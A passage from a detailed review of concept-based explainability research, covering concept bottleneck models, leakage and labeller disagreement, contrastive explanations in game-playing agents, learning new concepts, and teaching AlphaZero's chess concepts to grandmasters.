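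This is good evidence that a model can use extra information and still respond properly to corrections, but weaker evidence that people can understand such a model. The five largest weights don't show how much the 500 smaller ones contribute together, and the smaller ones must contribute a great deal here, because accuracy was nearly 26 points higher with them. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a concept-only model with an incomplete set of concepts can't offer a better one. That is reasonable if the user knows the explanation is partial. In the fur example she doesn't, because the extra information is inside the value of a concept she thinks she understands. He also accepts that leaked information may help a model learn misleading shortcuts, but regards this as a problem of neural networks in general.

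### When the person changes her mind

A detector can't match a concept that keeps changing. For example, the web user first counted botanical gardens as "gardening" and later excluded them. Suppose she labelled 1,000 pages, 60 of them about botanical gardens, and changed her mind after marking 40 of these as positive and before marking the other 20 as negative (invented numbers). A detector that perfectly matches her final concept would disagree with 40 labels and score 96%. One that matches her abandoned concept would disagree with only 20 and score 98%, so the usual test of comparing detectors with her labels would favour the wrong one.

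She can avoid this by relabelling the early pages, if the system helps her find them. Teso and colleagues list making changes easy to reverse as one principle for such systems, and that would help here too. Relabelling can't help with a case like the scooter with a seat, where the person may have no settled view.

A yes-or-no label also doesn't record how sure she was, and *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* found that this matters when people correct a model. *Measuring What Matters* shows that it also matters which concepts people are unsure about. It compares corrections from a simulated expert and a language model, each right about 80% of the time. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, but the language model's achieved only 11%. The expert was equally reliable on every concept, whereas the language model was guessing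 on the one that needed correction most often. Swapping the two sources' answers for that concept alone also swapped their results.

### When people disagree

If two people label the same cases and agree on a fraction a of them, no single detector can match both of them perfectly. Where they disagree, it can match only one. Its average agreement with the two is therefore at most

(1 + a) / 2.

In Michalski and colleagues' study, the limit for a shared detector is 94.5% for the bird patterns, on which people agreed 89% of the time, but only 75% for the pet patterns, on which they agreed half the time. Better training can't raise this limit, so the users either need separate detectors or have to agree on a definition first.

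This kind of disagreement is probably common. *Measuring What Matters* reviews the ten datasets that researchers use most often for concept bottleneck models and judges that eight contain subjective concepts, including four of medical images. At least six have erroneous or uncertain labels.

Majority votes hide much of the variation in how people label concepts. When all the bird photographs of a species shared one set of labels, Shin and colleagues' simulated user could remove every error by correcting all the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* used the original annotations for each photograph of 25 species. Its model identified 39.6% of the birds before any corrections and only 70.6% after the researchers replaced every concept value with the annotators' own answers. The models and the number of species differ, and the second result comes from a single run. Some of the variation between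 photographs is also real, since a wing may be hidden in one and visible in another. Even so, the bird concepts look far less clear-cut in the original answers than in the majority-vote labels.

### What each test can reveal

Researchers have four main ways to check a concept. None of them covers all four failures.

| Test | Accompanying property | Leakage | Changing or inconsistent answers | Disagreement |
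|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels held back from training | Only if the test data separate it from the concept | No | Only if someone labels cases twice | Only if several people label the same cases |
| Reading the definition | Yes, if the reader notices | Partly | Partly | Yes, if people compare definitions |
| Behaviour under intervention | Rarely | Yes | No | No |
| Synthetic benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Only simulated errors | No |

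The usual test compares the detector's output with labels held back from training, and it is the easiest test to misread. Koh and colleagues' 96.6% accuracy still means almost four wrong values per photograph, because each photograph has 112 concepts. *Measuring What Matters* gives another example, in which a model checks completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. On sharp images, the concepts were right 97.5% of the time, yet a quarter of the boards had at least one wrong concept value. On blurred images, accuracy fell to 92.3%, and more than half of the boards had at least one.

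A definition that people can read is the best protection against properties that merely accompany a concept. Lage and Doshi-Velez note that a user who has checked the definitions needs to inspect only the prediction function to understand the whole model. Their lists of codes also return only yes or no, so they can't pass on hidden information through a value such as 0.6. But people can approve a list that means something else, as the psychiatrist did after reading the diabetes codes for "overweight". This protection is also unavailable for most images, because they have no such list to read.

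Researchers can detect leakage by intervening on the predicted concept values and observing the effect. *Measuring What Matters* describes a version of this test that needs no concept labels. It rounds each predicted value to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). In the fur example, 0.9 and 0.6 both become 1, and the model then classifies the dogs as cats. Rounding doesn't change whether the model predicts fur, so the accuracy must have depended on extra information in the exact values.

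The benchmark applied this to models whose concepts or concept labels came from other AI models. For one kind of concept bottleneck model, inserting its own rounded answers lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points on the cases it changed, and inserting correct answers lowered it by about as much or slightly more. When an ordinary concept bottleneck model used concepts taken from the true rule, inserting its own answers did not lower accuracy, and inserting correct ones raised it by 25 points.

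A drop can occur even when the concepts are useful. Another kind of model, which represents each concept as a list of numbers, lost 16 points when given its own rounded answers but gained 18 when given correct ones, so it was using both the concepts and something else. Rounding can also remove justified uncertainty, such as a 0.6 for a partly hidden wing. It is therefore best to test a model with both its own answers and correct ones.

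The same problem appeared with real photographs. On a set of skin images, correcting all the concepts raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% when clinicians had labelled the concepts. When CLIP had labelled them, correcting one concept per image lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 62.4%. On the 25 bird species, the model with CLIP's labels started at 84.8%, far above the model with human labels, but fell to 44.5% when all its concepts were corrected. Choosing between the two bird models by task accuracy alone would therefore have favoured the one whose concepts matched people's less closely.

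Synthetic benchmarks let researchers find out why a model fails, because they know the rule that produced each label. The main one in *Measuring What Matters*, published in June 2026, has pictures of two types of fictional robot, Glorps and Drents. Each robot is described by nine body parts, and the researchers choose the rule that determines its type from some of them. They can hide a concept, mislabel it or make it too small to see without changing anything else.

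In one test, the researchers replaced "pointy feet" with six specific foot shapes, as a person who had seen only those six might. There were ten shapes among the test robots. After a simulated user had corrected every concept, the model classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet correctly, but only 77% of those with unfamiliar feet. With the original concept, the figures were 93% and 91%. The drop came from concepts that were too narrow, not from detection errors, since every value was now correct. With real photographs, this problem would have been hard to distinguish from poor detection or bad labels.

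The researchers warn that the robots are simpler than real tasks and that good results on them don't show that a model is safe to use. The robots are also unsuited to studying the human failures, because a robot's head is either square or round and nobody has to decide what the words mean. The simulated expert makes mistakes at a fixed rate, but its concepts never change. To study a concept like "anxiety" or "racism", researchers would need several people to label the same cases, then label them again later.

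## How can a person's concepts explain what an AI system does?

A program that plays a game or controls a robot makes a series of decisions, and each one affects what it can do next. People watching it often want to know why it followed one plan instead of another. An answer has to connect concepts to actions, for example by stating that a door opens only for someone who has the key. Listing the concepts present at each step, such as "holding the key" or "on the ladder", isn't enough, even if the concept detectors match what people mean.

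### The argument for shared symbols

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that AI systems should explain their decisions and take advice in symbols that people share. Symbols here are words and other labels with an agreed meaning. The argument has four steps:

1. People explain and instruct in symbols. They can also exchange raw data, such as videos or highlighted images, but interpreting these takes too much effort when a task is complicated. Even basketball players, who learn mostly by practice, have names for their moves.
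2. An AI system may be able to reason without symbols. Systems that learn their own representations often outperform those with representations designed by people, and in 2021 researchers disagreed about whether human-level intelligence needs symbols internally.
3. If a system does develop internal symbols, it will probably do so to save computation, and there is little reason to expect them to match the ones people use.
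4. Communication between people and AI systems should suit the people. A system therefore needs an interface in symbols that already mean something to them, whatever it uses internally.

The conclusion is fairly modest, because Kambhampati and colleagues want this interface to supplement images and demonstrations. The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which they support mainly by pointing out that humans developed language. They report no measurements of effort. The premise is most convincing for tasks with rules that people can state, such as which key opens which door, and less so for skills like keeping one's balance.

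The same interface would let people give advice. In a system called EXPAND, a trainer can name the objects that matter for an action. An object detector then finds them in the images, so she doesn't have to mark the regions by hand.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) agree that people and machines need a shared language but doubt that existing words are enough. They argue that machines have different concepts from people, so both sides need new words.

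### Does the explanation give the system's own reasons?

Suppose a game-playing program has learned to jump whenever a certain pattern of pixels appears. A user asks why it didn't walk, and the interface displays the answer that walking fails when a skull is in the way. This is true of the game, but the program may never have evaluated walking as an option. An explanation in the user's concepts can therefore be correct without stating why the system acted as it did.

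In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) present a method for producing such explanations. They say the explanation comes from the same internal model of the task that the system uses to plan, so if the system reasons correctly with that model, its behaviour will agree with the explanation. They concede that a system might not behave as its model implies. Someone would then have to test whether it does, since otherwise the explanation could lead people to trust the system too much.

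In their second reply, they drop the claim about the system's reasons. The explanation then covers only why one plan is better than another according to the model, regardless of how the system chose. This works well for someone planning with the system, who mainly needs to know whether her own idea would work, but it doesn't help an accident investigator find out what led the system to act.

### Answering a question about a foil

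A question about why something happened usually implies a comparison. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks why a vehicle took road A and wants to know why it didn't take another route. The answer may be that the other route would have taken longer. The alternative the person has in mind is called the foil, and an explanation that compares it with what happened is called a contrastive explanation.

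In the method of Sreedharan and colleagues, the user states the foil herself. Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game in which a character has to reach a key. The system's plan is to climb down, jump over a skull and go on to the key, at a total cost of 20. A user might ask why the character doesn't walk straight on at the skull, or why it doesn't attack the skull (an action the researchers added for illustration). The method works like this:

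1. The user lists the concepts she thinks matter, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", and gives positive and negative examples of each. The program trains a yes-or-no detector for every concept.
2. She sees the system's plan and proposes a foil.
3. The system runs the foil in its internal model, which may be a simulator or a neural network. If the foil turns out to be as good as the plan or better, the system can switch to it.
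4. If the foil fails, the program takes the first action that fails and looks for a missing precondition, which is a concept that must be present for the action to work.
5. If the foil works but costs more than the plan, the program looks for concepts that make its actions expensive.

In the first case, the answer is that "move left" requires "skull not on the left", which is false at that point. In the second, it is that attacking with the skull on the left costs at least 500.

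To find a missing precondition, the program starts with all the concepts that were absent when the action failed. It then samples other states by taking random steps from states in the plan or the foil. Whenever the action works in a sampled state, the program rules out every concept absent from that state, since the action can't require a concept it worked without.

For example, a made-up game might have the action "open door" and three concepts, "has key", "at door" and "lamp lit". The action fails when only "at door" and "lamp lit" are present. It works when all three concepts are present, and also when only "has key" and "at door" are. "Has key" is the only concept absent from the failed state, and it is present both times the door opens, so it is the candidate precondition. The user gets the explanation that the door won't open because the character has no key. "At door" may also be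 a precondition, but it was present when the action failed, so it can't explain the failure.

If the user added a fourth concept, "guard asleep", that was present only in the first success, it would start as a candidate because it is absent from the failed state. The second success would then rule it out. From the first success alone, the program could not tell whether the key or the guard mattered. If the program rules out every candidate, the user's vocabulary lacks the concept that the explanation needs.

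The program reports only one missing precondition, even if there are several, because social science research suggests that people prefer selective explanations. A player who fetches the key may therefore find that the door still won't open for some other reason.

For costs, the program calculates a lower limit:

C_abs(K, a) = min { C(s, a) : state s has every concept in K }

Here C(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, and K is a set of concepts. The limit is the action's minimum cost when those concepts are present. The program searches for small sets of concepts whose limits add up, over the steps of the foil, to more than the cost of the plan. It first allows one concept per step and adds more only if needed.

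For example, suppose that pushing a box from a pink cell costs 10 and every other action costs 1. An invented foil with two such pushes and four ordinary moves costs at least 2 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 24. If the plan, also invented, costs 15, the explanation needs only the concept "on a pink cell". However, the program can estimate the minimum cost of such a push only from the states it has sampled. If it has missed a state where the push costs 3, the statement "at least 10" is false.

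### Confidence and unreliable detectors

A concept that is present every time an action works may be there by chance. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that it is a precondition. With a perfect detector, each successful state that contains the concept changes this probability from P to

P / (P + q(1 − P)),

where q is the share of all sampled states that have the concept. A real precondition must be present in every success, while an irrelevant concept should be present only as often as it is elsewhere.

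In the door example, suppose P starts at 0.5 and 20% of states have the key (again invented numbers). The two successes raise the probability to 0.83 and then to 0.96. If 90% of states had the key, the same two successes would raise it only to 0.55, because the key would probably have been there anyway.

Detectors also make mistakes. Suppose the detector for "has key" recognises the key in 95% of the states that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. With these error rates, the probability after the two successes is 0.94. The door then opens a third time, but the detector reports no key. The probabilistic version lowers the probability of "has key" to 0.53 and keeps sampling, whereas simple elimination would rule the concept out at once. In the experiments, the probabilistic version dropped a concept only when its probability fell below 0.01.

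Even very accurate detectors need this allowance. A detector that misses its concept in 1% of states has a 63% chance of at least one miss in 100 states. Sreedharan and colleagues found that simple elimination sometimes removed the correct precondition and left no candidates, even though their detectors averaged more than 99% accuracy.

The calculation can still overrate a concept that merely accompanies the real precondition. If players usually pick up a rope along with the key, "has rope" will also be common in states where the door opens. The researchers checked for this in one game and found that irrelevant concepts were about as common in states where an action worked as in states generally, differing by at most 0.018. A similar assumption about costs held less well, with differences of up to 0.11. The researchers also treated the concepts as independent, although they noticed that many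 of the concepts people supplied overlapped or meant the same thing.

The user sees an explanation only if its probability is above a threshold, which whoever is responsible for the system has to choose.

### Results in two games

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the search on Montezuma's Revenge and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one version of Sokoban, pushing the box carried a larger penalty unless the player had first turned on a switch. In the other, the penalty was larger for pushing the box from pink cells.

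| | Montezuma's Revenge | Sokoban with switch | Sokoban with pink cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who named the concepts | The researchers | Six graduate students | Seven graduate students |
| Concepts used | 10 per screen | 18 | 32 |
| Average concept accuracy | 99.72% | 99.46% | 99.34% |
| Confidence in the explanation | About 0.5 for three foils, 0.86 for the fourth | 0.9996 on average | 0.998 on average |

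The search found the correct explanation every time, but there were only four foils in Montezuma's Revenge and one for each variant of Sokoban.

Confidence in the explanations for Montezuma's Revenge was low because the missing preconditions were concepts such as "not on the rope", which are true nearly everywhere. The search had already ruled out all the other candidates. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, point out that if the user's list is complete, the last remaining candidate must be the missing precondition. The probability formula does not account for this because it evaluates each concept separately. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, a user would have received none of the four explanations, although all were correct.

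The students described the Sokoban concepts but had no further part in defining them. The researchers grouped the descriptions, discarded four concepts they couldn't make sense of, and wrote scripts to find examples of the rest. Nobody asked the students whether the scripts captured what they meant, so the detectors' accuracy shows how well they matched the scripts, but not necessarily the students' concepts.

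The researchers also produced the Sokoban plans and all the foils by playing the games themselves. The experiments show that the method can find the rules of a game and state them in a person's terms, but they can't settle the objection about a system's own reasons, because no AI system chose the Sokoban plans.

### How people responded to the explanations

In a first study, 40 students chose between two explanations of why a foil was worse than the plan. One used concepts, and the other gave only the failed action or the cost of each step. Of the 20 students who saw a failed foil, 19 preferred the explanation that named the missing precondition, which is unsurprising because the other gave no reason for the failure.

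The result for costs is less certain. The main text reports that 16 of 20 students preferred the concepts, and the appendix reports 14. A standard two-sided test gives p = 0.01 for 16 and p = 0.12 for 14, so the preference is statistically significant only if 16 is the correct count. Students rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at about 3.5 out of 5 for preconditions and 3.2 for costs. Some wanted more information, such as which actions would have been possible when the foil failed.

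The second study measured what people could do with an explanation. Students played the version of Sokoban that required the switch, without being told this rule. Whenever they tried an impossible action, the game restarted and showed them either the missing concept or a saliency map from a trained AI player, which highlighted an area that included the switch. Sixty students took part, but the researchers excluded twelve who had not reported looking at the explanation.

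| Explanation | Players | Average time to finish | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps). They support the first premise of Kambhampati and colleagues' argument, at least for a game with a hidden rule. But telling players that the switch must be on nearly gives away the solution, and a hint written by hand might have worked just as well. The study also measured only how well people understood the game, not whether they could predict or judge what an AI player would do.

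### Systems that decide through concepts

Developers can avoid the objection about the system's own reasons by building a system that has to use the concepts. A concept bottleneck model does this for single predictions. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) does it for robots that plan several steps ahead. The planner uses predicates, each with a name and a detector. For example, "Holding(spot, apple)" is true when the robot Spot is holding the apple. The planner works out which predicates are true and then searches for a plan in those terms, so an explanation can refer to conditions that the planner used.

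An unreliable detector does more harm in such a system. If it wrongly reports that the robot is holding the apple, the robot may set off without it, and the explanation would correctly cite that false report as the basis for the plan. In Sreedharan and colleagues' method, the same mistake could produce a wrong explanation, but the robot would still have the apple. A missing concept also limits what the planner can take into account, whereas in their method it can leave a decision unexplained without affecting how well the finished system performs.

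Building a system around concepts is therefore most worthwhile when people need to check its reasons, as in an accident investigation. Even then, they have to check for leakage.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how a foil can shorten an explanation of this kind. BDI agents are programs that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A programmer arranges the agent's goals in a tree, with conditions for choosing each branch. In one example, an agent that wants coffee can use the staff kitchen, which requires a staff card, or go to a colleague's office or a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen.

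If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the full answer has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, the colleague with the coffee machine, was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the person asks why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the explanation has only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one. The program leaves out whatever the action and the foil (the alternative the person named) have in common, such as the wish for kitchen coffee. When the person doesn't name a foil, the program works out all the possible ones and keeps every part relevant to at least one of them.

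In a user study, Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers, and that these answers increased their trust, their feeling of understanding and their confidence that the system was correct. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. This may also apply to the Sokoban study, which couldn't test it because everyone received some kind of explanation.

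A BDI agent's programmer chooses the names in its tree. The answers give the conditions the agent really used, but a user can follow them only if she understands the programmer's terms.

### Describing language models and agents

Some researchers describe what an agent can do before anyone asks about a particular decision. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) points out that people often don't know which questions to ask about a new system, and that a list of the keystrokes available to a game-playing agent reveals little about what it can achieve. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023) presents a method that queries an agent whose workings are hidden and builds a model of its capabilities. The model uses terms its intended users already know and includes probabilities, since an action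 may not always have the same result.

These methods, like Sreedharan and colleagues' search, depend on trying things out, which is easy in a game but harder with an agent that sends emails or spends money, unless someone builds a realistic simulation. Recent work on language models has mostly used people's concepts to describe and control what a model writes.

*Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) presents a tool for this. As with LLooM, a user can define a concept such as "medical advice" in words, have a language model find the matching cases, and narrow the definition if the model applies it too broadly. The user can also combine concepts into rules. For instance, if a response contains both medical advice and a product endorsement, the tool can steer the model to remove the endorsement and add a source.

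Twelve AI safety experts at Apple tried the tool in one-hour sessions, working with 400 emails and text messages that a language model had summarised. They wrote new rules for problems such as summaries that assumed the wrong gender or repeated hurtful names. Some also noticed that blocking violent content could hide a physical threat that the recipient needed to know about. In a separate test, the tool matched cases to concepts with 85.8% accuracy.

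The sessions show that experts can use their own concepts to find and describe problems, even in material they know well. The explanations are incomplete, though. If the tool blocks a summary, the matching rule is the actual reason, but it doesn't explain why the language model assumed the wrong gender.

Agents that work for hours leave records too long for most people to read. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces Act-ONOMY, a set of categories for describing the records of agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In the paper's experiments, the categories made it possible to compare agents and find patterns that indicate failures. The researchers chose the categories, so a user who cares about some other distinction would have to add it.

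A person can also give a language model a concept by teaching it a new word. Hewitt and colleagues taught a model one word that controls the length of its responses and another that makes them more varied. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) also asks a model to describe the answers it gives in response to such a word, such as one for flattery. This description could help a person discover that the model has learned something different from what she meant. She would still have to compare it with the answers, because a model's description of a word may not match how it uses the word.

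## What if an explanation needs a concept the person has not supplied?

The search for a missing precondition covers only the concepts a user has supplied. Suppose a robot can pick up a box only when its gripper is empty, but its user has supplied just two concepts, "at shelf" and "light on". The robot tries to pick up the box while holding a cup, and fails. This invented table shows the failed attempt (A) and two successful ones that the program sampled afterwards.

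| State | At shelf | Light on | Gripper empty (not supplied) | Picking up the box works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

"At shelf" was present in state A, so its absence can't explain the failure. "Light on" was absent, so it is the only candidate. State B is consistent with it, but state C rules it out because the robot picked up the box in the dark. The user's concepts don't distinguish state A from state C, although the action fails in A and works in C. When no candidates are left, Sreedharan and colleagues' algorithm signals that the concept list is incomplete.

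If the program had stopped after state B, it would have named the light as the cause. So when its vocabulary is too small, the program can give a false explanation before it gives a warning. The risk depends on how common the wrong concept is in successful states. If the light is on in half of them, the chance that it will be on in all five states of a random sample is only 3%. If it is on in 90% of them, the chance that it will be on in all 20 states of a larger sample is still 12%.

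Explanations about cost have a similar check. Suppose pushing a box costs more on a wet floor, but the user has no concept for wetness. Whatever concepts the program combines, it will keep finding low-cost pushes on dry floors, so it can't show that the foil must cost more than the plan. If it still can't show this when it may use every concept on the list, that again signals a missing concept.

The signal can also be a false alarm, either because a detector overlooked a concept that was present or because an action has alternative preconditions. For example, a door may open with either a key or a code. A success with only the key rules out the code, and vice versa, so the list ends up empty although the user supplied both concepts. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues treat this as a missing concept too, since "key or code" would solve the problem. It remains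 unclear how often the signal is right, because the concept lists in their experiments with Montezuma's Revenge and Sokoban contained the correct answers.

### Asking the user for the concept

A user may know the missing concept and simply have forgotten to list it. For this case, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest showing her pairs of states. With the robot, the exchange might go like this:

1. The system shows her state A, with the cup in the gripper, next to state C, with the cup on a table. It asks for a concept that is present only in state C.
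2. She answers "cup on table".
3. The system shows her more successful states and asks whether the concept is present in each. In one of them the cup is in the sink, so her answer fails.
4. The system asks for another concept that is absent from state A but present in every success so far. She answers "gripper empty".
5. The system tests this answer on further successes until it is confident enough or she finds an exception.

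The last step could take a while. If the starting probability is 0.5, a concept present in 60% of all states needs six successes under the probability formula for preconditions before its probability passes 95%. A concept present in 90% of states needs 28, and few users would want to check that many pictures.

The system can make the comparison easier by choosing successes that closely resemble the failed state, which leaves fewer differences to consider. It can also highlight the parts of the picture that affect the decision-making program's decisions, but then it can only show successes in which that program would have chosen the same action.

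The procedure suits concepts that people can see. If the robot had failed because its battery was low, the two pictures might look identical. Sreedharan and colleagues offer the procedure as one possibility and report no trial with users, so nobody knows how often people would find the right concept or how many wrong answers they would give first.

### Learning a new concept from what follows it

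Once the user has named a concept, the system still needs a detector for it. Labelling random states is a slow way to train one if the concept is rare. For a hypothetical concept present in 5% of states, a user would have to label about 2,000 random states to find 100 positive examples.

*Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) presents PRESCA, which uses what the user knows about cause and effect to find likely examples of a new concept. PRESCA was built for stating preferences, but explanations also need detectors for new concepts. The test used a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft, in which an agent has to bring a ladder to a target. The agent can make the ladder from planks, or fetch a broken one from a storage area and repair it. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the system has no concept for that area.

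Suppose the system already has a detector for "has broken ladder", and the user tells it that the agent must be in the storage area to get a broken ladder. The system then explores at random and detects when "has broken ladder" changes from absent to present. The agent must have been in the storage area just before that change, so the system has found a positive example of "in the storage area" without anyone having to label it.

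The program then takes short random walks from there. An agent in the storage area will probably still be there a step or two later, so these walks should produce more positive examples, which the program asks the user to confirm. For negative examples, it picks random states, since the agent will be somewhere else in most of them.

The task is harder if the program has only a later concept, such as "has ladder". It must then learn the concept in between, "has broken ladder", well enough to find the storage area. To reduce the number of labels it needs from the user, the program asks them to draw a box around the intermediate concept in a few images, then labels other images automatically according to whether they contain a similar patch. These automatic labels contain mistakes, so the program tracks how often the resulting detector leads to useful examples. If that rate is low, it asks the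 user for labels again.

The agent can also make a ladder from planks, so the state before it gets one may be unrelated to the storage area. The user therefore has to confirm such examples.

| Concept known at the start | Labels from the user | Boxes drawn | Labels needed without the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has broken ladder | 303 | 0 | – |
| Has ladder | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| Ladder at target | 382 | 30 | 689 |

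Soni and colleagues then penalised the agent for entering any state that the new detector identified as the storage area. On all ten maps, the agent delivered the ladder and stayed out. An agent without the penalty always went in, but the researchers had ensured this by giving it an extra reward for picking up the broken ladder.

The program wasted few questions. In the easiest case, it needed 303 labels to collect the 100 positive and 200 negative examples that its settings required. However, Soni and colleagues did not run a version that asked about random states or used ordinary active learning, so the experiment doesn't show how much work the causal information saved. The answers came from a simulated user that never made a mistake. Even 303 labels is far more than the 16 images Pixie needed before it could make predictions, although PRESCA's detector had to be accurate enough to guide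 an agent.

The same idea could work for the robot. If it is holding the box now and wasn't a moment ago, its gripper must have been empty just before it picked up the box. The saving would be smaller, though, because random states would include plenty of examples of an empty gripper.

PRESCA keeps each new concept so that later users don't have to teach it again. A later user might draw the boundary of the storage area differently, though, so she should check the detector before relying on it.

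### Chess ideas that grandmasters had to learn

Sometimes the user can't name the missing concept because she doesn't have it. Sreedharan and colleagues write that a system would then have to teach her the concept and find an intuitive label for it, and that they know of no method general enough to do this.

Chess is a good test because people have studied it for centuries and programs have long played it better. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

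Like TCAV, their method represents a concept as a direction in the network's activations, but nobody has to supply examples of it. The researchers compare the continuation that AlphaZero prefers with a worse one that it considered, and look for the simplest vector v that separates them at every step t:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the better and the worse continuation, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in v. Keeping this sum small leaves most values in v at zero. An all-zero vector would also satisfy the formula as printed, so the search must have another requirement, such as a minimum difference. Other positions where the same vector separates good continuations from bad ones serve as examples of the concept.

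To find which of the resulting vectors were useful for teaching, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. For each concept, they looked for a version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

They then checked whether each remaining vector was easier to reconstruct from activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in humans' games. This eliminated another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

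The student learned more from a concept's examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But it also improved more on random positions after studying the concept's examples. The examples may therefore have improved its chess in general, which makes it harder to tell how much it learned about the concept itself.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

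| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. This standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern and average would have a standard error of at least 0.32 across 13 concepts. The gain could still be statistically significant, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be if the published standard error were correct.

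The study also had no human comparison group. The machine student's results could be compared with training on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The players may simply have learned to expect surprising moves. Schut and colleagues, who describe the study as a proof of concept, acknowledge this possibility but reply that players at this level always look for moves that aren't obvious. Their reply is reasonable, but a control group would have settled the question.

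These concepts are hard to put into words, as one puzzle shows. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised this one. The grandmaster's score on the concept rose from zero of four puzzles to two of four. The researchers described the concept as best they could, but conceded that it may not be clear what its examples have in common.

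### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, so they had no name for what they had learned. Hewitt and colleagues propose giving such concepts new words. A word is short enough to use often, and people can combine it with words they already know, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A new word also reminds people that the machine's concept may differ from theirs. If researchers call part of a network "sentiment" because it responds to happy and unhappy reviews, they may assume that it matches the human idea.

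One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. The training data consist of requests containing the word, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves as before whenever the word is absent.

To learn a concept from the model, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma, a language model from Google, write several responses to each request and score them for quality. They trained a new word on the responses with the highest and lowest scores, so that it would stand for "good" as Gemma scores it. When they used the new word to ask for an extremely "good" tiramisu recipe, the response was effusive. When they asked for an extremely "not good" one, Gemma refused to give a recipe, although the training had never used the word with "not". Across 50 responses of each kind, Gemma's scores averaged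 3.8 out of 5 for "good" and 3.2 for "not good".

This experiment shows that a person can learn something about a model from a word, in this case that Gemma gives refusals low scores. But people already have the words "effusive" and "refusal", so it doesn't show that anyone needed a new one.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, published in October 2025, tests whether a model can explain its new words. The model answers a series of questions about each word, such as what kinds of responses it describes, and another model, Gemini, summarises the answers. For a word trained to produce incorrect answers, the model's description identified them as incorrect. Some questions did not produce useful descriptions for some words, so the summaries draw on many answers.

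The paper also describes training words for three concepts labelled "short", "numerical" and "likely", and using them alone and together. The words controlled the responses better than examples in the prompt did, especially when "likely" was involved, which supports the claim that new words can be combined. However, people had chosen what the words should mean, such as the one for incorrect answers, so they could tell whether a word's description was right. If only the machine had the concept, they would have nothing to compare the description with.

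### Translating the concept or teaching it

Instead of teaching people new words, a system can translate the machine's concepts into ones they already have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* gives some support for this approach, since it found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's activations, although the program was trained without human games. If machines and people often arrive at similar concepts, a translation will often be good enough. The user also doesn't have to learn a new concept, and she can compare the translation with what she knows and object if it seems wrong.

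A translation loses whatever sets the machine's concept apart from the nearest human one. "Provoke a weakness" is a true description of AlphaZero's bishop move, but a player who knew only that would not know when the idea works. A longer description could include those conditions. Hewitt and colleagues accept that any concept may have a description, but argue that it could be too long to use in conversation. They also expect the gap to grow as machines become more capable than people.

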